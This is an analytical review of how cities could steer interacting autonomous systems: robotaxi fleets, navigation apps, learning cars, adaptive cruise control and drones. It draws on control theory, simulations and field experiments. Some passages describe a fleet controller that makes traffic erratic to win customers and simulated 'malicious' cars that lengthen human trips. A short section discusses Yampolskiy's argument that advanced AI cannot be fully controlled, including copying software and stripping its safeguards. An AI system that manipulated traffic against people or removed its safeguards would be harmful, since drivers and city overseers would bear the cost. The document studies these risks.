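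The single-input result also fails when the nodes are all alike. Liu and Barabási show that giving every node the same rate of decay doesn't change the rank. If both districts lose 10% an hour, any gap between them shrinks by itself, but the city can't create one. Thousands of cars with identical software are therefore hard to control for anyone who can only broadcast one signal to all of them. A fleet operator avoids this problem because it can send each car its own instructions.

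How much effort it takes to steer a network matters as much as whether it can be steered. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that the energy needed depends strongly on the number of driver nodes. According to Liu and Barabási, the energy needed in the worst direction grows roughly as e^*N* for a network of *N* nodes with one driver, and as e^(*N*/*N*_D) with *N*_D drivers. For 100 nodes, this gives about 10⁴³ with one driver and about 22,000 with ten. The formulas leave out constants, so these numbers aren't actual amounts of energy, but they show how much a few extra drivers can help.

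### Full control is more than a city needs

Under Kalman's definition, a system is controllable if inputs can move it from any state to any other. Biologists objected that this requirement is too strict. Müller and Schuppert (2011) noted in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* that laboratories had turned one type of cell into another by adding between one and five regulatory factors, although a mammalian cell has about 30,000 genes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that 80% of the nodes need separate control.

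In their reply, Liu, Slotine and Barabási said that reprogramming a cell means moving it between a few stable states, which is a smaller task than full control. They conceded that their maps of gene networks were very incomplete and that a fuller map would lower the 80% figure considerably. They added that driving a hub with many followers is enough if the differences between the followers don't matter. A city that only wants to reduce its total number of robotaxis can therefore do so with one toll.

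D'Souza, di Bernardo and Liu (2023), in *Controlling complex networks with complex nodes*, relax the goal further, suggesting that it may be enough to keep a system away from collapse or move it towards any one of many good states. They also describe pinning control, in which an engineer directly controls a relatively small share of the nodes, and the links between nodes bring the rest to the desired state. This can work where the machines already respond to their neighbours, as cars in a line do.

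These results mostly assume linear behaviour, so they don't establish whether a particular city can be controlled. Linear models ignore limits such as the fact that a district can't hold fewer than zero cars, a full street can't take more, and a council can't raise a toll indefinitely. How to extend the network methods to nonlinear systems is still an open question, according to D'Souza and colleagues. A city that passes Kalman's test on paper may be uncontrollable in practice. Occasionally, a city that fails the test may be controllable, because nonlinear effects can provide ways to steer it that the linear model lacks.

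### Too many situations to plan for

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of responses a controller has limits how far it can narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose a traffic centre faces *D* kinds of disturbance and has *R* possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most *R* of the disturbances, so at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain. A centre with three plans for twelve kinds of incident will therefore get at least four different results, however it chooses among the plans. If only one result is acceptable, it needs at least twelve plans.

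The assumption about outcomes need not hold for every disturbance. If a mobile phone mast has a battery, a short power cut doesn't affect it, so the city doesn't need to respond. Gershenson and colleagues call this buffering. A city can therefore satisfy the law by making fewer disturbances matter, as well as by acquiring more responses.

They also conclude from Ashby's law that a controller with as much variety as the whole transport system would always be optimal in the circumstances. This seems too strong, because the law sets only the minimum variety a controller needs, and a controller with every response available may still pick the wrong one.

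The urban theorist Luís Bettencourt has argued that detailed central planning of a large city is computationally intractable, however much data the planner has. The number of possible plans is enormous, but that alone doesn't make a problem hard. For example, 20 cars and 20 waiting passengers can be paired in 20! ways, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, yet a standard method finds the best pairing in some thousands of steps, without listing the alternatives. Similarly, searching for driver nodes in the Texas grid by checking every set of nodes would take far too long, but the matching method is fast.

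Other urban problems are hard to solve. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest set of rounds for a large delivery fleet in a reasonable time, so companies deliver their parcels using good plans that may not be the best. A planner would also have to know what millions of people want to do tomorrow, which no computer can calculate from today's traffic. Bettencourt's argument is therefore convincing against an ideal plan for everything, but much weaker against the more modest aim of keeping junctions clear and ambulances moving, which many different arrangements would achieve.

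### Does emergence rule out control?

People can control some systems that have emergent properties, so emergence alone doesn't make a collection of technologies uncontrollable. The pressure in a gas cylinder arises from the motion of many molecules and is not a property of any single molecule, yet anyone can lower it by opening a valve. Traffic jams are also emergent, and road authorities prevent some of them by holding cars back at motorway entrances.

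In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) makes a more careful case that people can't fully control advanced AI. He deliberately takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves ordinary cases to future work. At the other extreme, he calls a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable. Traffic signals and charging timers are much closer to that program than to a superintelligence. A robotaxi's trained driving software lies somewhere in between, and his argument doesn't show whether people can fully control it.

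Yampolskiy says that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, which fits the mechanisms of joint failure, but this is far from showing that the task is impossible. When he surveyed the debate over whether AI can be controlled, he found no rigorous proof on either side. One "theorem" he reproduces holds that nobody can keep every advanced AI in the world under control, because someone could copy a safe program, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. A city's problem is narrower, because pirated driving software still needs a car, which the police can stop.

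The standard of success also differs. Yampolskiy says there is no such thing as partial safety when human extinction is at stake. Cities already accept partial control of fire, flooding and human drivers, and would presumably accept it for interacting AI systems if the remaining harm were small and reversible.

His example of a car is still useful for cities. A passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym. An official who tells a fleet to halt usually wants implicit control, but a system built to obey instantly may stop every car wherever it happens to be.

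### Steering without a forecast

Control often works without prediction. Liu and Barabási describe the governor on James Watt's steam engines, in which spinning balls swung outwards when the engine ran too fast and worked a valve that slowed it. This required no forecast of the engine's load. Gershenson and colleagues argue that cities should rely on feedback of this kind because some disturbances will always be unexpected.

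A small calculation shows why it works. Let *x* be the number of cars above the target on the approach to a bridge. An unknown disturbance *d* adds up to 10 cars a minute, and a controller diverts *Kx* cars a minute:

*x*′ = *d* − *Kx*.

With *K* = 2, the excess settles at no more than 10/2 = 5 cars, whatever causes the disturbance and however it varies within its limit.

Feedback has to be fast, though. If the controller acts on a count that is τ minutes old, the corrections settle down only if *K*τ is less than π/2. With *K* = 2, the delay must be less than about 47 seconds. With a longer delay, each correction arrives too late and overshoots by more than the last. If the delay is five minutes, *K* must stay below 0.31, and a steady inflow of 10 cars a minute then leaves an excess of at least 32. A better controller can remove a steady error but not the delay. So even an official who doesn't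 need a forecast needs recent data and a quick way to act on it.

Self-organising traffic signals apply feedback at every junction. A simple version gives green to whichever approach can clear the most cars per second, counting the time lost in switching. Suppose the main road has the green light and one car passes every two seconds, a rate of 0.5 cars per second. Ten cars are waiting on the side street. Switching would take 5 seconds and clearing them another 20, so the side street's rate is 10/25 = 0.4, and the main road keeps its green. If traffic on the main road thins to one car every three seconds, its rate falls to 0.33 and the signal switches.

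Under this rule, the side street's rate stays below 0.5 however long its queue grows, because cars need two seconds each even after the switch. The side street therefore never gets a green while the main flow continues. A second rule can prevent this, for example by serving any approach that has waited two minutes.

In 2008, Stefan Lämmer and Dirk Helbing published a design for self-organising signals that used a similar pair of rules, one to clear traffic efficiently and one to keep queues from growing without limit. In their simulations, each rule did badly on its own in heavy traffic, but together they reduced both the average journey time and its variability. Neighbouring signals also formed green waves without a central timetable. Because each signal sets its own timing, local control can supply the variety that Ashby's law requires without anyone listing the combinations.

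Simulated drivers may not behave like real ones, and Gershenson and colleagues acknowledge that purely local control sometimes does worse than control that uses information about the whole network. More importantly for a city full of autonomous systems, a signal rule that keeps queues short for a given flow of traffic may not keep them short when a navigation service redirects drivers in response to the signals.

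Some prediction is also possible without a detailed forecast. D'Souza and colleagues mention that systems approaching a tipping point often fluctuate more and recover more slowly. If small deviations die away at a rate λ per minute, readings one minute apart have a correlation of e^(−λ). When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Operators could watch for such a rise without knowing what will trigger the change. But it would not warn them of a sudden blackout in a healthy network.

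### What this means for an emergency order

This theory can help a city judge a proposed emergency power, although it cannot be used to estimate how likely the city's systems are to get into trouble, and it gives no reason to think that trouble would be beyond correction. For example, an order that halts every robotaxi in the city is a single input that acts on all the cars alike. It can bring the number of moving cars to zero, but it cannot control where each car stops, and some may stop in front of a fire station. To clear the entrance, somebody has to know which cars are there, be able to direct those cars in particular, and move them before more vehicles pile up behind them.

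## Models and simulations of vehicle fleets, navigation services and drones

Researchers use equations and computer simulations to study how vehicle fleets and navigation services affect city traffic, because no city would let a company route all of its traffic as an experiment. In some models a large fleet makes journeys longer and less reliable, while in others automated cars save most of the time that people spend in traffic. Much of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, mainly about who knows what before setting off and how closely cars follow each other.

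### A fleet that gains from erratic traffic

Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, ask how an operator would route its cars if it cared mainly about winning customers. Their model has one origin, one destination and several parallel routes, each of which gets slower as more cars use it. Every car can drive itself. Each day, drivers choose whether to drive and pick their own route or let the fleet operator pick it, and they can switch easily between the two.

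Drivers differ in how they feel about being driven. If a trip with the fleet takes *T* minutes on average, it feels like γ*T* minutes, where γ is the driver's discount factor. Someone who likes to read on the way might have a γ of 0.7, and someone who distrusts the machine might have a γ of 1.3. Drivers join the fleet if γ*T* is less than the expected time on the best route they could choose alone.

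If the fleet spreads its cars over the routes in the same way every day, drivers soon learn which route is fastest. The operator can't offer anybody a shorter trip, so it can't attract drivers whose γ is above 1. It can still keep everybody else, and this may even help the city. In one of the paper's examples, under the most efficient split of traffic, one route takes 2 units of time and the other 2.5. Half the drivers are indifferent to automation (γ = 1), and the fleet always gives them the faster route. The other half have a γ of 0.8 or less, so the slower route feels like 2 units or less to them. Nobody gains by leaving the fleet, and total travel time is as low as possible.

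A problem arises when the operator also wants to attract the reluctant drivers. Suppose there are two identical routes, each of which takes 20(1 + *q*) minutes when a share *q* of all cars uses it. (Jamróz and colleagues don't specify a unit of time, and 20 minutes makes their numbers easier to picture.) γ is 0.7 for 90% of drivers and 1.3 for the reluctant 10%. If the fleet splits the cars evenly, every trip takes 30 minutes. That feels like 39 minutes to the reluctant drivers, so they drive themselves.

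The operator can do better by tossing a coin each morning. On heads it sends 90% of the cars down route A and 10% down route B, and on tails it does the reverse. The crowded route then takes 38 minutes and the clear one 22. It always gives the clear route to the reluctant drivers and the crowded one to the rest:

- A reluctant customer travels for 22 minutes, which feels like 1.3 × 22 = 28.6.
- An enthusiastic customer travels for 38 minutes, which feels like 0.7 × 38 = 26.6.
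- A driver who leaves the fleet doesn't know which route will be crowded and expects (22 + 38)/2 = 30.

Both groups prefer to stay, so the fleet keeps the whole market.

This works because the operator causes the congestion and so knows where it will be. Let *T*ᵣ be the time on route *r*. A driver who has to choose a route in advance can get at best min E[*T*ᵣ], the lowest average time of any route, which is 30 minutes. The operator can give selected customers E[min *T*ᵣ], the average of each day's lowest time, which is 22 minutes, so it could attract anyone with a γ below 30/22, or about 1.36.

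This leaves the enthusiasts worse off. With an even split, their trip would take 30 minutes and feel like 21, but now they sit in traffic for 38 minutes. They stay anyway, because driving themselves would feel worse. The average trip rises from 30 minutes to 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 22 = 36.4 minutes, an increase of 21%.

Travel times on each route now have two peaks, at 22 and 38 minutes, with nothing in between, whereas on an ordinary road they have one peak and a long tail of slow days. For people who have to be at work on time, if a minute late is twice as bad as a minute early, the best plan is to allow 38 minutes every day and arrive 16 minutes early on half of them. Jamróz and colleagues show that drivers would allow for the slow days like this only if those made up more than a third of all days, and accidents and roadworks are usually rarer than that.

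The weakest assumption is that outsiders can't find out which route is clear. If they could, a driver who left the fleet would get home in 22 minutes, which beats what either group of customers experiences, so even the enthusiasts would leave. Live traffic maps provide some of this information, although they show the crowd only once it is on the road. The strategy also depends on one operator dominating the market. The paper describes how a fleet could get there by first copying the routes that human drivers would choose, which attracts the 90% who like automation, and starting to alternate only afterwards. The model shows that competition for customers can reward a company for making traffic erratic, but it gives no reason to think that any operator does this today.

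### What a city could infer about a hidden fleet

Any traffic counter would detect a fleet that swung 80% of all traffic between two roads. Subtler coordination is harder to detect because the fleet's cars look and drive like any others. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) examines whether a city could work out how many fleet cars are on each route from total car counts alone. The fleet could consist of automated cars or of people who always follow the same navigation app.

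They assume that the fleet's controller minimises a weighted sum of the total travel time of its own cars (with weight λ_F) and that of everybody else (with weight λ_H). A selfish fleet has λ_F = 1 and λ_H = 0. They prove that if λ_F is greater than λ_H, and travel times rise with traffic in a suitably regular way, at most one division of the traffic into fleet and non-fleet cars fits the counts. But the city must already know the fleet's size and both weights.

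A small example shows how the inference works. Two routes each take 20 + 0.2*q* minutes with *q* cars on them. The city counts 55 cars on the first and 45 on the second, so the trips take 31 and 29 minutes, and it knows that 20 of the cars belong to a selfish fleet. Adding one fleet car to a route costs the fleet that car's own travel time plus 0.2 minutes for each fleet car already there. A controller that has minimised its total must have made this cost equal on both routes:

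31 + 0.2*f*₁ = 29 + 0.2*f*₂, with *f*₁ + *f*₂ = 20.

The solution is 5 fleet cars on the first route and 15 on the second. If the fleet's objective also included slowing everyone else down (λ_H = −1), the same counts would imply 10 fleet cars on each route. A city that assumed the wrong objective would therefore infer the wrong split, and it could not detect the error from that day's counts.

The method can't trace a fleet that gives everyone's time equal weight. Such a fleet fills the gaps other drivers leave until traffic reaches the most efficient split, so many different divisions of traffic between the fleet and other drivers produce the same totals. This limitation is minor because a city has little reason to look for a fleet that is helping it.

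A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only one fleet, whose controller already knows what the other drivers will do that day and plans for that day alone. Jamróz and Kucharski leave open the cases of several fleets and of objectives that span many days, such as winning customers. Another serious limitation is that the method finds numbers of cars but doesn't identify individual cars, so an official who needs the entrance to a fire station cleared would still depend on the operator.

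### Cars that learn their own routes

The coin-tossing fleet follows a controller's plan, but cars without a controller might also harm other drivers if each learned by trial and error which route suited it. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, using SUMO, an open-source program that simulates the movement of individual cars.

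The experiment had 1,200 drivers, two origins, two destinations and three routes between each origin and destination. Human drivers chose routes at random but favoured those that had been quick for them before. After 1,000 simulated days, automated cars replaced 377 of the drivers. Each car had its own small neural network and could not communicate with the others. The cars learned for 3,000 days while the remaining humans kept their habits, and then the humans and the cars both adapted for another 2,000 days.

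Akman and colleagues repeated the experiment with six rewards. The table gives the change in average travel time from the all-human period to the end, so negative values mean shorter trips.

| What the automated cars tried to do | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten their own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten their own trip and their group's | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
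| Shorten their own trip and everyone's (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten their own trip and lengthen the humans' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's trip (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen the humans' trips (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

In the first four rows the cars hardly differ, even though one reward was meant to help people and another to hurt them. As long as a car's reward included its own travel time, it took the best route and pushed a few humans onto worse ones. The harm was small, since 0.7% of a three-minute trip is little more than one second. But it was uneven, and human drivers between some origins and destinations lost time while others gained. Part of the automated cars' advantage may come from the model's human drivers sometimes choosing a slow route at random.

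Traffic as a whole got slower when the cars were altruistic, meaning they were rewarded for speeding it up. A likely reason is that one car's choice barely changes the average for hundreds of others, so the reward carries almost no information about whether that choice was good.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave each car a more precise signal. They reran each simulated day with one car removed and recorded how the other cars' travel times changed. The difference is the removed car's marginal cost, the delay it causes others. They added this marginal cost to the car's ordinary reward for a short trip and called the result social awareness.

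Their main test uses 22 drivers and two routes. The shorter route has a yield sign where it meets the longer one, so any car that takes the longer route makes the others wait. Everyone is best off if all take the shorter route, and the human drivers learn this within 200 days. When ten selfish automated cars replace ten of the humans, the automated cars fail to find the same solution in the time allowed, but they find it when they have social awareness. Under fixed traffic conditions and with three learning methods, the average trip falls from 64–70 seconds to about 51 for the remaining humans, and from 62–66 seconds to 57–59 for the automated cars.

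In this test, the best outcome for each car is also the best for the group, so there is no conflict of interest. The selfish cars were simply slow to learn. Psarou and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose this rare case. They also tried the street network of Saint-Arnoult, where the two outcomes differ, with 111 drivers, ten of them automated. Social awareness cut the total travel time from 27,493.9 seconds to 27,488.8, about a twentieth of a second per driver. The total varied by more than that between repeated runs with selfish cars. The automated cars together saved about seven seconds, nearly all of it from one car. When the cars considered only their effect on other automated cars, the total travel time for all traffic was slightly longer than with selfish ones.

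An operator can't rerun a morning in a real city with one car missing, so it would have to estimate marginal costs in a simulator and hope that they carried over. Training time is also a concern, because the automated cars in Csömör needed 5,000 days of practice, or almost 14 years of daily trips. Any company would do most of that training offline, where wrong assumptions about how people drive would go unnoticed until the cars reached the street.

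### Where an 80% gain comes from

Simulations of how cars move, rather than how they choose routes, can give far more optimistic results. In *MIXSim*, Haris and Roncoli (2026) model traffic as a fluid that flows through short stretches of road and queues at signals. On a grid with 16 signalised junctions, the total time that vehicles spend travelling or waiting to enter falls by 80.1%, from 2,114.72 vehicle-hours with only human drivers to 421.01 with only automated cars. The average for the 5,760 simulated vehicles falls from about 22 minutes to just over 4.

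Nearly all of this follows from one pair of numbers. Haris and Roncoli assume that a human driver stays 3.0 seconds behind the car in front and an automated car 0.9 seconds. Each car also takes up 5 metres when stationary. The greatest flow that a lane can carry is then

*v* / (*v*τ + *L*),

where *v* is the speed (about 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second), τ the average time gap and *L* the 5 metres. This gives 1,000 cars an hour for human drivers and 2,400 for automated ones.

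Their simpler test shows how that affects queues at a single junction. Two approaches share the green time equally, so each can discharge 500 human-driven cars an hour, but 850 arrive at the peak, making a long queue inevitable. Capacity rises to about 706 when half the cars are automated, still too low, and to about 889 when three quarters are, which eliminates the queue. The simulated results follow this arithmetic closely. Total time falls from 243 vehicle-hours to 88 with half the cars automated and 38 with three quarters, then hardly changes as the share rises further.

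The human gap of 3.0 seconds looks too long. Traffic engineers commonly estimate that about 1,800 or 1,900 ordinary cars an hour can pass through a green light in one lane in good conditions. Half of 1,800 is 900, which is enough for the 850 cars that arrive. At that rate, the junction would have no lasting queue with human drivers, and automation would save little.

Haris and Roncoli also varied the gap that automated cars kept on the grid, with 45% of the cars automated. The result was 1,232 vehicle-hours with a gap of 0.6 seconds, 1,753 with 1.8 seconds, and 2,291 with 3.0 seconds, the same gap as for human drivers. The gain therefore depends on manufacturers choosing short gaps. Cautious robotaxis would reduce capacity in this model if they left longer gaps than human drivers do.

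Short gaps also raise the earlier problem of delays adding up along a line of cars. In the simple model of that problem, a car with a 0.9-second gap must respond within 0.45 seconds to stop dips in speed from growing. *MIXSim* can't show whether real cars would manage this, because its traffic adjusts to the right speed instantly. It also doesn't model cars that stop in a junction to wait for help. Its results are best read as an estimate of the benefit of short, stable gaps in streets that are already overloaded.

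### Navigation services and crowded shortcuts

Cornacchia, Nanni, Pedreschi and Pappalardo (2024), in *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*, simulated traffic in which a growing share of drivers followed a navigation service's advice. As that share grew, routes became less varied, and traffic and emissions became concentrated on fewer roads. The advice could reduce total carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers followed it, but the benefit shrank or disappeared beyond a certain share, which depended on the city and the service.

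The two identical routes from the fleet example show how a navigation app's benefit can reverse as more drivers use it. Suppose that, out of habit, 70% of drivers take route A and 30% take route B, so the average trip lasts 31.6 minutes. An app then sends all its users to B because it is faster. If 29% of drivers use the app, traffic splits evenly and the average falls to 30 minutes. At 57%, about 70% of drivers are on B and the average is back at 31.6 minutes. If everyone uses the app, all the cars are on B and the trip takes 40 minutes. Unlike in Braess's paradox, no new road is involved, and the harm comes from the app failing to account for how its advice changes traffic.

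A good service would detect that B was filling up and send later users back to A. How well that works depends on how recent its data are and whether it accounts for the drivers it has just redirected. Competing services make this harder, since each can detect the others' users only after they have joined the traffic. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the services' algorithms, so their simulations have to rely on the routes the services recommend or on imitations of the algorithms.

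### Conflict chains in the air

A drone that dodges one aircraft may fly into the path of another. Air traffic researchers define a conflict as a predicted breach of the minimum distance between two aircraft. If each avoidance manoeuvre causes *r* new conflicts on average, one original conflict grows into 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) conflicts in all. This total is 1.8 at *r* = 0.45 and 10 at *r* = 0.9, and at *r* = 1 the chain of conflicts no longer dies out.

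Crowding makes both parts of the problem worse. Doubling the number of drones roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. If *r* also doubles, from 0.45 to 0.9, the total number of conflicts rises about 22-fold.

The European Metropolis project simulated very dense traffic of drones and small passenger aircraft over a future city. *Metropolis: Relating Airspace Structure and Capacity for Extreme Traffic Densities* (Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) compared four ways of organising this traffic, from free flight on direct routes to fixed tubes in the sky. A fairly light rule that assigned each range of headings its own altitude layer gave the best balance. More rigid designs did worse, partly because they crowded aircraft into limited space.

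Much of the benefit arises because aircraft that fly in similar directions approach each other slowly and so meet less often. If drones at speed *v* fly in random directions, the average relative speed of two of them is 4*v*/π, or 1.27*v*. In a layer limited to headings within 45 degrees of each other, the average falls to 0.26*v*, so the same number of drones in that layer would have only about a fifth as many conflicts. This works even if the drones have no information about each other's plans. A later project, Metropolis 2, examined how much of the separation a central service should handle and how much the drones should handle themselves.

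These simulations also rely on assumptions about how drones behave. Strong winds between tall buildings, lost radio links or two manufacturers with incompatible avoidance rules could raise *r*. The layers also create a weak point, because a drone has to cross other layers when it climbs or descends, which delivery drones do on every trip.

### What simulation can establish

One well-built example is enough to refute a general claim. Anyone who argues that competition will force fleets to route traffic efficiently has to explain what rules out the coin-tossing operator. Researchers can also use simulations to find out which assumptions matter, because they can change one number and rerun the same morning. For example, Haris and Roncoli's results show how much depends on the time gap.

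These models are much weaker as forecasts. A model can calculate what happens if an operator alternates its routes, but not how likely an operator is to do so. It also includes only the interactions its builders put into it. None of the road models here includes a mobile network or a team of remote assistants, so none could have produced the overload that occurred during the San Francisco blackout. A simulation that shows no problems is therefore poor evidence that a city is safe from surprises.

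Cities can easily check some of the models' predictions. If a dominant fleet were alternating its routes, travel times on those routes would show two separate peaks that accidents and weather couldn't explain. If the assumptions in *MIXSim* are right, a green light on a street with no automated cars should release about 1,000 cars an hour per lane, which an engineer could test in an afternoon with a stopwatch. That figure should rise to about 1,170 once a quarter of the cars are automated.

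## Experiments with automated cars and with language-model agents

Engineers have used real cars to test one of these mechanisms thoroughly, the growth of speed dips along a line of traffic. The cruise control in ordinary cars often makes the dips grow, but a single car following a suitable driving rule can reduce them among twenty others. Researchers have also studied how groups of language models coordinate, although those experiments are much less like anything that happens on a street.

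### Jams that need no obstacle

In the best-known experiment, published in 2008, a Japanese team led by Yuki Sugiyama asked people to drive 22 non-automated cars round a single-lane circuit 230 metres long at a steady 30 km/h. *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, an article in the maths magazine Plus, reports that traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave developed and travelled backwards round the circuit. Some cars almost stopped in it, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. The circuit had no bottleneck, and the jam moved backwards at the same speed as jams on real motorways.

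The short gaps between the cars may explain this. Each car had about 10.5 metres of road. If a car is 4.5 metres long, that leaves a gap of 6 metres, which takes 0.72 seconds to cover at 30 km/h. In the simple delay model described earlier, a line of cars with that gap is stable only if drivers respond within 0.36 seconds, and few people can react that quickly.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in the United States with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. One car could control its own speed while a person steered it. When people drove every car normally, a wave appeared within three minutes in each run.

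The controlled car's rule was to hold the average speed of the traffic instead of copying the car in front. Suppose the car in front alternates between five seconds at 10 metres per second and five seconds at 5 metres per second. If the follower holds 7.5 metres per second, the gap grows by 12.5 metres and then shrinks by the same amount. The follower never has to brake, so the cars behind it have no speed changes to respond to. But if it holds 8 metres per second, it gains 5 metres on the car in front every ten seconds and soon has to brake.

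The real car was just as sensitive to the choice of speed. At 7.5 metres per second, it almost removed the wave. When the researchers raised its target speed to 8, a wave came back, and another appeared after they switched the controller off. The table compares the jammed period of each run with the best period under control.

| How the car chose its speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
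|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with a target from an outside observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, with a similar target | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Program that estimated its own target | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The middle row shows that the benefit comes mainly from the driving rule, since a person with a speedometer achieved at least half of that benefit. The bottom row shows that smoother traffic isn't always faster, although the 2.5% loss is small.

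These percentages probably overstate what would happen on a road. Each comes from the best stretch of a single run, and Stern and colleagues told the other drivers to close any gaps, so that only the controlled car could smooth the traffic. On a street with several lanes, another driver would cut into a 12-metre gap. Still, the experiment shows that controlling fewer than 5% of the vehicles can change how all of them move, which is encouraging for a city that can influence only one fleet.

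### Cruise control that amplifies braking

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows down to keep a gap behind the car in front. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested whether a line of ACC cars would amplify small dips in speed, which can cause jams. They recorded how seven 2018 models from two manufacturers followed a lead car, over more than 1,200 miles of driving, and fitted equations to each model's behaviour. From these they calculated that a line of any one of the seven models would amplify the dips, at both its shortest and its longest gap setting.

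They then tested one car model in a real line, with seven identical cars following a leader at 50 mph (80 km/h) at the shortest gap setting. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the seventh slowed by 25 mph, so the drop in speed grew by about 23% per car on average. The last car was now below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so the system disengaged and the driver had to take over. The fitted equations had predicted that the last car would slow by only 21 mph, so the real cars were less stable than predicted.

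The sensors' delay is only part of the problem. According to the fitted equations, this model brakes very gently, at about 0.5 metres per second squared when it is 10 metres too close to the car in front. An engineer who tuned the system for one passenger's comfort might well choose such a gentle response. If the delay is set to zero in the equations, all seven models still amplify slow dips in speed at both settings.

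Even an unstable line of cars doesn't necessarily amplify every dip. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) studied a 2015 luxury electric car and found that moderately long lines of it could damp some disturbances and amplify others. But the negative result wasn't limited to American cars. Ciuffo and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reached the same conclusion from similar road and track tests in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control on motorway traffic* (2021).

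None of this shows that ACC is worse than people, who also cause jams. The 2019 test of seven car models didn't compare ACC with human drivers, and Gunter and colleagues warned that ACC might still outperform them.

In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that the way people vary and adapt their driving keeps traffic stable. In their main example, 25 people drove in single file on a straight road in Hefei, China, behind a leader that averaged 39 km/h. Small changes in speed died out and no wave formed. A simulated line of cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC) behind a leader produced six bands of slow traffic, which got worse as they moved back along the line.

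They attribute the difference to how people choose their gaps. Below about 24 km/h in their analysis, even cautious drivers stay fairly close. Above that speed, cautious drivers leave much more room than a fixed time gap would require, which lets them brake later and more gently when the car ahead slows. The 22 ACC cars in the Joint Research Centre's public database, which covers five European test campaigns, keep nearly the same time gap at every speed.

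The explanation is plausible, and it could also account for the jams on the rings. The length of a ring track limits the average gap between cars, and Stern's drivers had instructions not to try to leave extra room.

The size of the claimed effect is much less convincing. In the calmest of four scenarios, the simulated ACC fleet uses 370% more fuel than the human drivers, and its root mean square acceleration is 6.2 metres per second squared. In another scenario it is 8.5, which is close to emergency braking. Passengers would not tolerate that, and the tyres would soon wear out. One possible reason for such high figures is that Zhou and colleagues simulate fleets that average between 13 and 45 km/h with parameters from Gunter's field tests. In the study of seven models, Gunter's group fitted its equations to driving at about 80 to 90 km/h, and four of the seven systems don't work below 40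 km/h.

The results for human drivers are also open to question. In 25-car experiments in Hefei, Jiang and colleagues (2014) found that differences in speed grew along the line, although by less and less with each car. The safest conclusion is that human drivers sometimes damp small dips in speed that today's ACC would amplify. Zhou and colleagues say that their fuel figures come from one calibrated system and that more adaptive automation may behave differently.

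Long lines of identical cars are also rare. If 30% of the cars on a street had the same system and their order were random, there would be about a 1 in 4,600 chance (0.3⁷) that the seven cars behind a given leader all had it. At 80%, the chance would be about 1 in 5. Red lights also break up lines of city traffic before a dip can pass through many cars. The danger is therefore greater on urban motorways than on ordinary streets, and it would grow if one supplier's software came to dominate. A robotaxi might not have the fault.

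### A hundred cars on a motorway near Nashville

The CIRCLES project, a consortium of American universities, tried to modify cruise control, a cause of traffic waves, so that it would reduce them. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes the basic idea as giving the cars' ordinary ACC an estimate of the traffic further ahead. In November 2022 the project put 100 modified cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, for five days. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* mentions only Nissan Rogues, but the technical account, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also lists Cadillacs and Toyotas.

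The control system had two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, estimated the state of traffic along the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A controller in each car then determined how to use that target, based on what the car could detect around it.

In 97 of the 100 cars, this controller was a neural network that had learned by trial and error in simulation. Its inputs were the car's own speed, the target speed, the current cruise control settings and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, but not the distance to that vehicle. It adjusted the ordinary ACC by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel, which changed the set speed or switched between time gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It had no direct control of the brakes. A separate rule kept the set speed between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5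 mph above the car's recent speed.

This is a sensible way to limit a learned program, because even its worst commands must pass through a fixed rule and a factory safety system. But it doesn't remove the risk that comes from cars interacting. A hundred cars that each obey safe limits could still slow down together if, for example, the Speed Planner sent them all a bad target.

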